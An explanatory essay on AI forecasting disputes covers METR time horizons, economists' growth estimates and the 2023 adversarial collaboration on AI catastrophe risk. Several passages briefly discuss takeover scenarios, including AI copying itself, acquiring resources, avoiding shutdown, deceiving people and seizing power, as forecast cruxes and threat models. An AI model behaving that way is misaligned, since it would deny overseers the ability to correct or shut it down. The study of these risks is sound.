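Outsiders can't check the November evidence as thoroughly as titotal checked the model. METR removed from the public report its evidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it calls the 80% a guess. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people shortening their forecasts, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Much of this agreement is not independent, because it comes from people reacting to the same METR report.

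### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts use METR's time horizons, so a fault in the measure could affect all of them. METR times people on a set of tasks, records how often an AI system succeeds at each one, and fits a curve relating its success rate to how long the task takes people. Critics have questioned the choice of tasks, the people METR timed, the small number of long tasks and the curve. Kokotajlo, who relies on the measure more than most, lists several of these problems himself.

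METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems with tests that show whether a solution works. One commenter on titotal's critique argued that other work, such as forecasting or graphic design, would give drastically different time horizons. Another replied that METR's trend was about average in preliminary comparisons across several kinds of task. Both could be right, because AI may be much worse at some kinds of work but improving at a similar rate.

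The people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, so they took longer than specialists would have. The AI Futures Project suggests that timing top experts would make the horizons perhaps five times shorter. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so at four to seven months per doubling, AI would reach a given horizon 9 to 16 months later, but the rate of growth would be the same.

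Differences in skill among the people who did METR's tasks would affect the measured growth rate. Kokotajlo understands that METR used more skilled people for the longer tasks. Suppose a strong programmer finishes a task in four hours that would take the people who did the short tasks eight. An AI system that can do the task is then credited with only four hours, so the measured horizon grows too slowly. Correcting this would make AI progress look faster, though Kokotajlo doubts that it makes much difference.

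The fitted curve can also give an AI system a shorter time horizon after the system improves. In an invented example, a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 70% of four-hour tasks, and there are no longer tasks. The usual S-shaped curve, extended beyond the data, puts its 50% horizon at about 35 hours. If the system improves to 90% on the one-hour tasks and stays at 70% on the others, the curve becomes steeper and the horizon falls to about 10 hours. Kokotajlo points out that METR's method allows this. Longer tasks would make it less likely by showing where the success rate drops. But at the end of 2025 none of METR's tasks took people more than about 30 hours, and each increase in length makes new tasks more expensive to build and time. Kokotajlo feared that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027.

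These are good reasons not to treat a three-hour horizon as proof that AI can do any three hours of a programmer's work. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI is improving fast. The 80% horizon rose about twelvefold in 14 months. An error that made every horizon five times too long would not produce any of that growth. To explain the whole rise, the error would have to have grown twelvefold over the same period. Cornfield made a similar argument about Fisher's gene.

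The measure's most serious weakness for forecasting is that nobody knows what horizon an AI needs to replace programmers. A threshold of ten years is 80 times as long as one of a month and a half, so at METR's original rate of growth, AI would reach it more than three and a half years later. This uncertainty matters more than the fivefold error from the choice of people, and better statistics can't resolve it. Someone who has worked on large software projects is better placed to judge the threshold, though people in AI companies disagree about it too.

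METR's November investigation relied mainly on the combined test score instead of time horizons. Most of those tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, so the objection about the choice of tasks still applies. But METR did publish results under different assumptions about the tests' difficulty, and according to 凤凰网, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest estimate leaves hardly any acceleration to explain. Critics who can say why the assumptions behind it are better therefore deserve more weight than critics who only say that tests are imperfect.

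### A vote share reported as a probability

Forecasting specialists can also make technical mistakes, and the Forecasting Research Institute made one in its first report on LEAP. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But it had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality.

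A predicted share of the vote is not a probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. With three scenarios, the same 23% can hide very different beliefs:

| What the expert believes | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| It will certainly get 23% of the votes, and "moderate" will get most of the rest | 23% | 0% |
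| A 10% chance that it gets 95%, and a 90% chance that it gets 15% | 23% | 10% |
| A 50% chance that it gets 40%, with the others on 30% each, and a 50% chance that it gets 6% | 23% | 50% |

Even a scenario's chance of getting the most votes is not quite the same as its chance of coming true, because panelists choose the closest of the three descriptions even if none fits the real world well.

A reader of the institute's online summary noticed both problems. The institute corrected the wording in its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. titotal agreed with the criticism, discussed it with the institute and published a longer explanation. Neither critic could give the correct probability, because it can't be calculated from the answers.

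The mistake meant that one prominent figure could not be used as a probability, but it did not affect LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores, electricity use or investment, which came from separate questions. LEAP avoided the problem in a later question about AGI by asking how likely it was that most of the panel would agree. The reader found the mistake by comparing the survey's wording with the published claim, which requires no knowledge of how AI works and no forecasting record.

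## Economists and AI researchers on growth

Forecasting AI's effect on economic growth requires both knowledge of economics and a view of what AI will be able to do, so most forecasters have to rely on work outside their own field. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, while some AI researchers think it could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. The disagreement matters for AI risk because rapid growth and automation would leave governments and companies less time to learn from early failures.

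### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. He treats the economy as a collection of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu uses four numbers:

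- AI could help with or take over tasks that make up about 20% of the economy.
- Using AI will be worth the cost for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- Where firms use AI, it cuts labour costs by 27%.
- Labour makes up about 53% of the cost of these tasks.

Multiplying them gives the result:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments it relies on used tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

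The multiplication is ordinary economics, but two of the inputs depend heavily on what AI could do in about 2023, and both are now out of date. The 20% comes from ratings of which tasks a language model of that time could speed up. The 27% is an average from two experiments in which early AI assistants helped people write documents or answer customers. Those experiments didn't measure how much a firm saves when AI does a whole task alone, as it now can with many software tasks that take people hours. The 23% was always a rough guess, because it comes from a study of computer vision.

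Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses newer studies of what AI can do and how much it saves firms. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that it projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. They also cite an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, roughly eight to twenty times Acemoglu's figure.

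Even large corrections to the inputs would not produce explosive growth. Doubling each of the share of tasks AI can do, the share worth automating and the cost saving would raise the gain eightfold, to 5.3% over ten years. That is about half a percentage point a year, which is economically significant but far below 30%.

The formula's omissions are a bigger limitation. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it. His estimate doesn't include AI speeding up scientific research, for example. The formula is also an approximation for modest changes and would not work for an economy in which AI did nearly everything. These are good reasons not to use 0.66% as a forecast for such an economy, but they don't show what the right number would be.

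### The argument for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), both then at Epoch AI, consider AI that can replace people in most or all work. They call growth explosive if the world's output in one year is at least 30% above its previous peak.

Today a country can use its output to make more machines but not more adult workers. If AI can do people's work, the country can also use its output to make AI workers, who increase output, which allows it to make still more of them. Some AI workers can also do research, and everyone can use a new idea at the same time.

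Whether growth speeds up depends on two quantities. Suppose that doubling all the machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β if technology stays the same, and that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^r. Growth accelerates if:

β + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, from a study of the American economy that allows for new ideas getting harder to find. The argument for setting β to 1 is that one could build a second copy of every factory and office. In that case, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, so the next doubling comes sooner. If shortages of land or energy reduced β to 0.6, doubling the inputs would multiply output by only 1.9, and growth would slow down. Like the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* model, the accelerating version reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can only describe a limited period.

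Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. In a second model, with no technological progress, output grows by more than 30% a year if the computing power that replaces one worker costs less than:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations a second, one estimate of the human brain's computing power. That much computing cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. If replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, growth at the same saving rate would be only about 6% a year. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which many jobs would need.

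Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, but perhaps not soon. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and buildings and roads cover less than 2% of its habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before energy or land became a limit, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year. They also consider regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI reliable, and judge each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

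The table separates the main inputs to the two arguments by the knowledge they need.

| Input | Used by | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can help with or do | Acemoglu | AI capability |
| Share worth automating within ten years | Acemoglu | AI capability, prices, how firms adopt technology |
| Labour saved per task | Acemoglu | AI capability, how people work |
| Labour's share of costs | Acemoglu | Economics |
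| Returns to research and to scale | Erdil and Besiroglu | Economics |
| Share of output invested | Erdil and Besiroglu | Economics |
| Computing needed to replace a worker | Erdil and Besiroglu | AI capability |
| Tasks left to people, and for how long | Erdil and Besiroglu | AI capability, law, consumer tastes |

Acemoglu took his inputs on AI capabilities from other people's studies, and Erdil and Besiroglu took most of their economic inputs from published research. Either side can reasonably work out what would follow if inputs from outside its field are right, but it is risky to treat those inputs as settled.

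### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Besiroglu debated the argument with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation. They agreed to assume AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, which removed much of the disagreement about capability. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would then continue for at least a decade at ten or more times its rate over the past century. Clancy gave 10% to 20%.

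Besiroglu also put the chance that someone would develop such AI this century at about 80%. Multiplying 80% by 65% gives 52%, which matches the "about even" odds in his paper with Erdil. A reader who trusts his economics but not his forecast of AI can keep the 65% and replace the 80% with another estimate.

Clancy's main objection is that invention takes many different tasks, and none of them can be skipped. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, the people who used to do them can retrain and help with the other half, so progress only doubles in speed. He thinks something like this has been happening for a century. If each year machines take over 1% of tasks and new inventions become 1% harder, the effects cancel out and growth stays at about 2%. This would explain why electricity and computers changed daily life without producing a visible jump in American growth.

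Besiroglu replies that a bottleneck is rarely so strict. A design team with unlimited AI help and few human engineers can still use some of the extra help to get more from each engineer. Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for this. If people still do a share f of tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by:

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

ρ is negative, and the further below zero it is, the harder it is to make up for a scarce task by doing more of the others. Clancy's strict bottleneck is the extreme case, in which output is multiplied by 1/f.

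| Tasks people still do | Strict bottleneck | ρ = −2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

Estimates of how well machines have replaced labour in the American economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, which favours Besiroglu. But these estimates are based on machines that did particular jobs, and may not apply to AI that does three quarters of all tasks. The assumption of unlimited machine work is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could replace at most 100 million workers.

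The speed of automation matters as much as these multiples. A sixteenfold increase over ten years is growth of 32% a year, while the same increase over fifty years is less than 6%. Besiroglu expected the computing needed to automate 90% of tasks to arrive at most a few decades after the computing needed for the first 20%. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow things down. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. Some jobs have no written record for AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice. People may want human teachers and judges. Doctors, builders and airlines need official permission for what they do.

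Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once, for instance by launching a hundred rocket designs, and could replace some tests with simulations. He also expects the prospect of enormous wealth to weaken regulation. Clancy calls many of these replies speculative, and he seems right, since they assume that AI will be powerful enough to remove the obstacles to its becoming powerful. But Clancy doesn't say in his list how long each delay would last. A five-year clinical trial delays one drug by five years, though a hundred trials can run at the same time.

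He doesn't claim that any single bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth. If five obstacles each had an independent 15% chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against this sort of calculation because several obstacles all depend on how easily AI work can make up for scarce human work. The true figure would then be lower, but several objections that each look weak can still justify considerable doubt.

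Besiroglu said he couldn't judge whether rare earth metals would run short, and Clancy doubted that growth models work so far outside the conditions economists built them for. By the end, Besiroglu considered anything from 25% to 75% a reasonable estimate. The low end of that range is close to Clancy's 20%. Besiroglu and Erdil now have a financial interest in the question because, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They still expect explosive growth, but they think the AI needed for it won't arrive before 2045.

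### A survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put these questions to much larger groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who spent about eight hours each on the survey. About half of the AI experts worked on AI policy rather than at AI companies. Only about 3% of the experts invited took part. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the team reweighted their answers by experience and region, which made little difference.

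Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but companies need not have adopted it.

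Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more sceptical, with 45% for slow and 13% for rapid. The table shows the groups' median economic forecasts, overall and assuming the rapid scenario. The labour force is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, currently about 62%.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
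|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force in 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

No group's median forecast is close to 30% growth, even in the rapid scenario. For 2045 to 2049 in that scenario, the median AI expert gave a one in ten chance of growth above 9.3%, and the median economist gave a one in ten chance of growth above 7%. The economists' forecast for labour force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, or about 11 million people at today's population. Ageing explains much of the rest of the decline. Even with rapid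 progress, economists expected 6% unemployment in 2050 and AI experts expected 8%, so both groups thought most people without work would stop looking for it.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by the slow spread of earlier inventions. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Many AI researchers lack this relevant knowledge, but AI in the rapid scenario could presumably do most of the work of installing itself, which none of those inventions could. The survey also showed past growth rates next to the questions, which may have drawn participants' answers towards those rates.

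### Capabilities or effects

The economist Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' forecasts. For GDP growth up to 2030, 84% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from their giving the scenarios different probabilities. For the labour force in 2050, different expectations within the same scenario accounted for 40% of the variance, and different scenario probabilities for 0.2%.

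The contrast overstates how much economists disagree about AI's effects. Two economists can expect different growth in the slow scenario because they disagree about immigration or trade, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about AI's effects. A better measure would compare how much each economist expects growth to rise when AI progress is rapid instead of slow. Participants may also have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it was small, because the written explanations described broadly similar systems.

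The importance of capabilities also depends on their expected effect on the economy. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. If one economist gives it 20% and another 7%, and both expect growth of 3.3% in that scenario and 2.4% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 percentage points. If both instead expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, their forecasts would differ by nearly 4 points. So Cunningham could be right about people who believe in explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues could be right about most economists.

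This limits how far new evidence about AI will bring the two sides together. LEAP panel members who answered in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than participants in this survey did, but made similar economic forecasts. At the median forecasts, an economist who became certain of rapid progress after METR's November report would raise expected growth only from 2.5% to 3.3%. To change economists' minds, AI researchers therefore need to explain why adoption would be faster than before, which another benchmark result won't do.

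### Computer scientists who expect slow adoption

Some AI researchers agree with the economists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of that change. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They are computer scientists making a claim about organisations, just as Clancy, an economist, made claims about what would be hard for AI.

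Part of their case lies within their own field. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. That result bears directly on whether AI can do the inventing that explosive growth requires, although better models could change it within months.

They have less authority on organisations, and many economists make the same comparison with electricity, so their agreement with those economists adds little independent evidence. But they go further than most sceptics by asking whether people could remove the bottlenecks. For instance, if clinical trials delay new drugs, regulators could accept more computer simulation. Successful reforms of this kind would make growth faster than the sceptics expect.

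Slow adoption would also protect people from some dangers more than others. If a hospital takes ten years to trust AI, its staff have that time to notice the AI's mistakes. But slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay an AI system that automates research inside the company that built it, which is the kind of danger *AI 2027* describes. Someone can therefore accept the economists' growth forecasts and still expect little warning of a catastrophe.

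### AI's effect on output so far

So far AI has affected the economy mostly through spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Much of the equipment is imported, which limits the effect. Adding the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total to about 0.6%. This is close to Acemoglu's 0.66% only by coincidence, because he estimated productivity gains, which Furman's calculation leaves out.

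The spending does count against one of Acemoglu's economic assumptions, that AI would raise investment only modestly. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion for the AI buildout from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, more than past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. The spending reflects the returns investors hope for, though, which may differ from what they earn.

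There is little evidence on how AI has affected productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find only small effects so far and think that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI little or not at all. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is somewhat more positive. He estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American labour productivity since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). The economist Ilian Mihov told 冯 that he saw no AI miracle in the figures, and calculated that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

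If Furman is right, AI has already delivered a gain almost as large as the one Acemoglu expected over a decade, though labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, the rate the median economist in the survey forecast for the late 2020s under moderate AI progress. He does not expect the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

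These figures don't refute Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, which is about AI that can replace most workers. In their model, even steady automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. But this makes the argument hard to test in advance. Forrester's model of the world had a similar problem, because the years before a collapse looked like ordinary growth.

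## Finding what a lasting disagreement depends on

Clancy and Besiroglu understood each other's arguments about growth and still gave very different probabilities. In such a dispute, looking for a crux is more useful than looking for a misreading. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main dispute. If both sides share a crux that events will soon settle, the reader can wait for the answer. If they share no such crux, the disagreement may come from something broader than AI, such as what each side considers the normal course of events.

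### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after superforecasters and AI experts had remained far apart in the XPT, and published the results in 2024. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. To find 11 concerned participants, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew about AI, choosing people they expected to put the risk above 10%.

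The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe a comparable course in forecasting for the concerned group.

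The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Eight weeks of argument changed very few participants' minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the growing political response to AI as their reason.

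Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: the groups didn't understand each other, they expected different events by 2030, they expected different events later, or they disagreed about matters that go beyond AI.

### Whether the groups understood each other

At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave similar accounts of the case for low risk, which was that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger rest on theory rather than examples. Their accounts of the case for high risk were also largely similar, and included the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

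A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. That argument directly answers the sceptics' own point that many things would have to go wrong. The researchers also judged the summaries themselves instead of asking each group whether the other had described it correctly, and some participants complained of being misunderstood. The groups came close to passing the restatement test, but the study doesn't show that they passed.

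### What each group expects in the long run

The groups agreed about how capable AI would become this century. They disagreed about how soon it would do serious harm, and how much.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| By 2100, AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 1% | 32% |
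| At least one very bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, from 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| The same, from 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The forecasts for separate periods don't add up to the thousand-year totals because each figure is a median. A very bad outcome could be extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

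The near-agreement over a thousand years shows that the sceptics do not think AI is harmless. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But the 30% and the 40% may refer to quite different futures. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100.

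The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. Some important tasks might still need people, robots might improve more slowly than software, and societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. The last reason is a claim about politics and economics. The median sceptic gave it a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

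### Slow change or the fate of less intelligent species

The groups also started from different base rates. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. Inventors often promise transformations that don't happen, and useful machines take decades to spread. Humanity has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which suggests roughly a 1 in 3,000 (0.03%) chance of extinction in the next century. Anyone who expects a sudden break with that record should have to explain why.

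The objection is that none of those 3,000 centuries included machines more intelligent than people, so the record can't show how dangerous such machines are. The forecast that global temperatures would not change failed for a similar reason.

The concerned group began with what happened to other animals when humans arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents, usually without anyone intending it. On this view, it would be surprising if humanity survived once AI is far more capable than people.

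But people choose how to train AI and can test it before using it, whereas mammoths had no control over what humans were like. Many species also survived the arrival of humans. One sceptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill every cockroach on Earth. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often species had died out after humans appeared. The concerned group's best reply is that an AI system could kill people as a side effect of using the land and energy that people need.

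Each group's choice of reference class nearly determines its answer in advance. A reader can instead ask whether advanced AI will be more like earlier inventions, which had no aims of their own, or more like a new species. Field's survey found much the same division among AI experts. Researchers can partly investigate that question by studying how current systems behave, so their evidence should count for more here than either group's preferred base rate.

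### How far to trust an argument with many steps

The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. For AI to kill everyone by 2100, someone has to build a system far more capable than people, it has to acquire dangerous goals, safeguards have to fail, and the system has to be able to reach people in every remote place. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary agreed with the sceptics, saying that many arguments in academic philosophy have plausible premises but convince hardly anyone except their inventors. The commenter added that if an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments.

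That last inference also applies in reverse. Several concerned participants also had strong public forecasting records, and the sceptics' arguments did little to change their views.

A participant the researchers call Teshi made the stronger objection that the sceptics treat survival as the default. Suppose a catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. The risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 97%. Both descriptions have five steps, so counting steps can't show which is correct. The reader has to ask what would happen if nobody did anything special to prevent a disaster.

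Another commenter suggested that the concerned group uses long arguments because its position requires them. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the record, while someone who expects a break has to explain how it would happen. This is a good answer to the charge that AI safety researchers just like elaborate theories. But as the first commenter replied, it doesn't make long arguments any more reliable.

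Earlier disputes suggest counting only the untested steps in an argument. The forecast of global warming relied on physics that scientists had measured, while Forrester had assumed most of the links in his model of the world. Researchers can test whether current AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, but they can't yet test whether a far more capable system would do so, or whether governments would fail to stop it.

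A reader can also check for special pleading by asking someone who accepts the long argument about AI whether they trust similar arguments on other subjects. A forecaster who rejects the AI argument for having many steps should say whether they also reject long arguments that new technology will be safe.

### Measuring the value of an answer

To find out whether different expectations about the next few years explained the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each possible crux mattered using value of information, which is how much a person can expect their estimate to change when they learn the answer to a question. A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind has little value of information if they are almost sure the event won't happen.

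Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance. They think a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears they will raise their estimate to 6%, and if it doesn't they will lower it to 1%. These figures are consistent, because 20% of 6% plus 80% of 1% is 2%. One simple measure is the average squared change in the estimate:

0.2 × (0.06 − 0.02)² + 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.02)² = 0.0004

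Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would move the estimate to 100% or to zero:

0.02 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.98 × (0 − 0.02)² = 0.0196

Dividing 0.0004 by 0.0196 gives about 2%, so the warning sign provides about 2% of the information that the final answer would.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a different measure of change, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If an estimate moves from q to p, the divergence is:

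D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Let U be the final outcome and c the possible crux. The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

For someone whose current estimate is q, a question can be worth at most −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), the value of learning the final answer. The researchers report each question's value as a percentage of this maximum. By their measure, the warning sign in the example is worth about 8%, four times as much as under the squared measure. The logarithms give more weight to the tripling from 2% to 6%, which the squared measure treats as a change of only four percentage points. The logarithmic measure suits extinction better because the dispute is largely about small probabilities, but percentages from the two measures aren't directly comparable.

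A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would each raise or lower the probability of some final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what events would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction through AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters later compared some of these with popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The sample was tiny, and a single enthusiastic participant could push a question to the top. The rankings are therefore less reliable than the general lesson that popular questions are often uninformative about catastrophe.

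### Which cruxes each group valued

The table gives median answers from the 2023 collaboration for some of the possible cruxes. At the start, the sceptics put the risk at 0.10% and the concerned group put it at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
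| The median superforecaster puts extinction through AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

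Each group's most valuable question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seizing power in practice.

Faster economic growth, which economists and AI researchers argue about so much, was a poor crux. Settling that argument would not settle the one about catastrophe, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it alone. Such growth could show that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, or that people have learned to control it.

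In the study of conditional trees, the superforecasters again cared most about actual harm. Their most informative question was whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. The experts' most informative question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI that passed alignment tests. That question had 15% of the maximum informative value for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters.

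Seven superforecasters also considered four warning signs: AI systems restricting many people's basic freedoms, experts judging an extinction-level pathogen feasible, the million deaths, and developers shutting down an expensive system that had sought power. If all four occurred, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to 10%. That is still below the 17% the experts gave without assuming any of these events. A legislator who waits for evidence that would persuade these superforecasters may have to wait until AI has done great damage.

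### What has happened on dangerous capabilities

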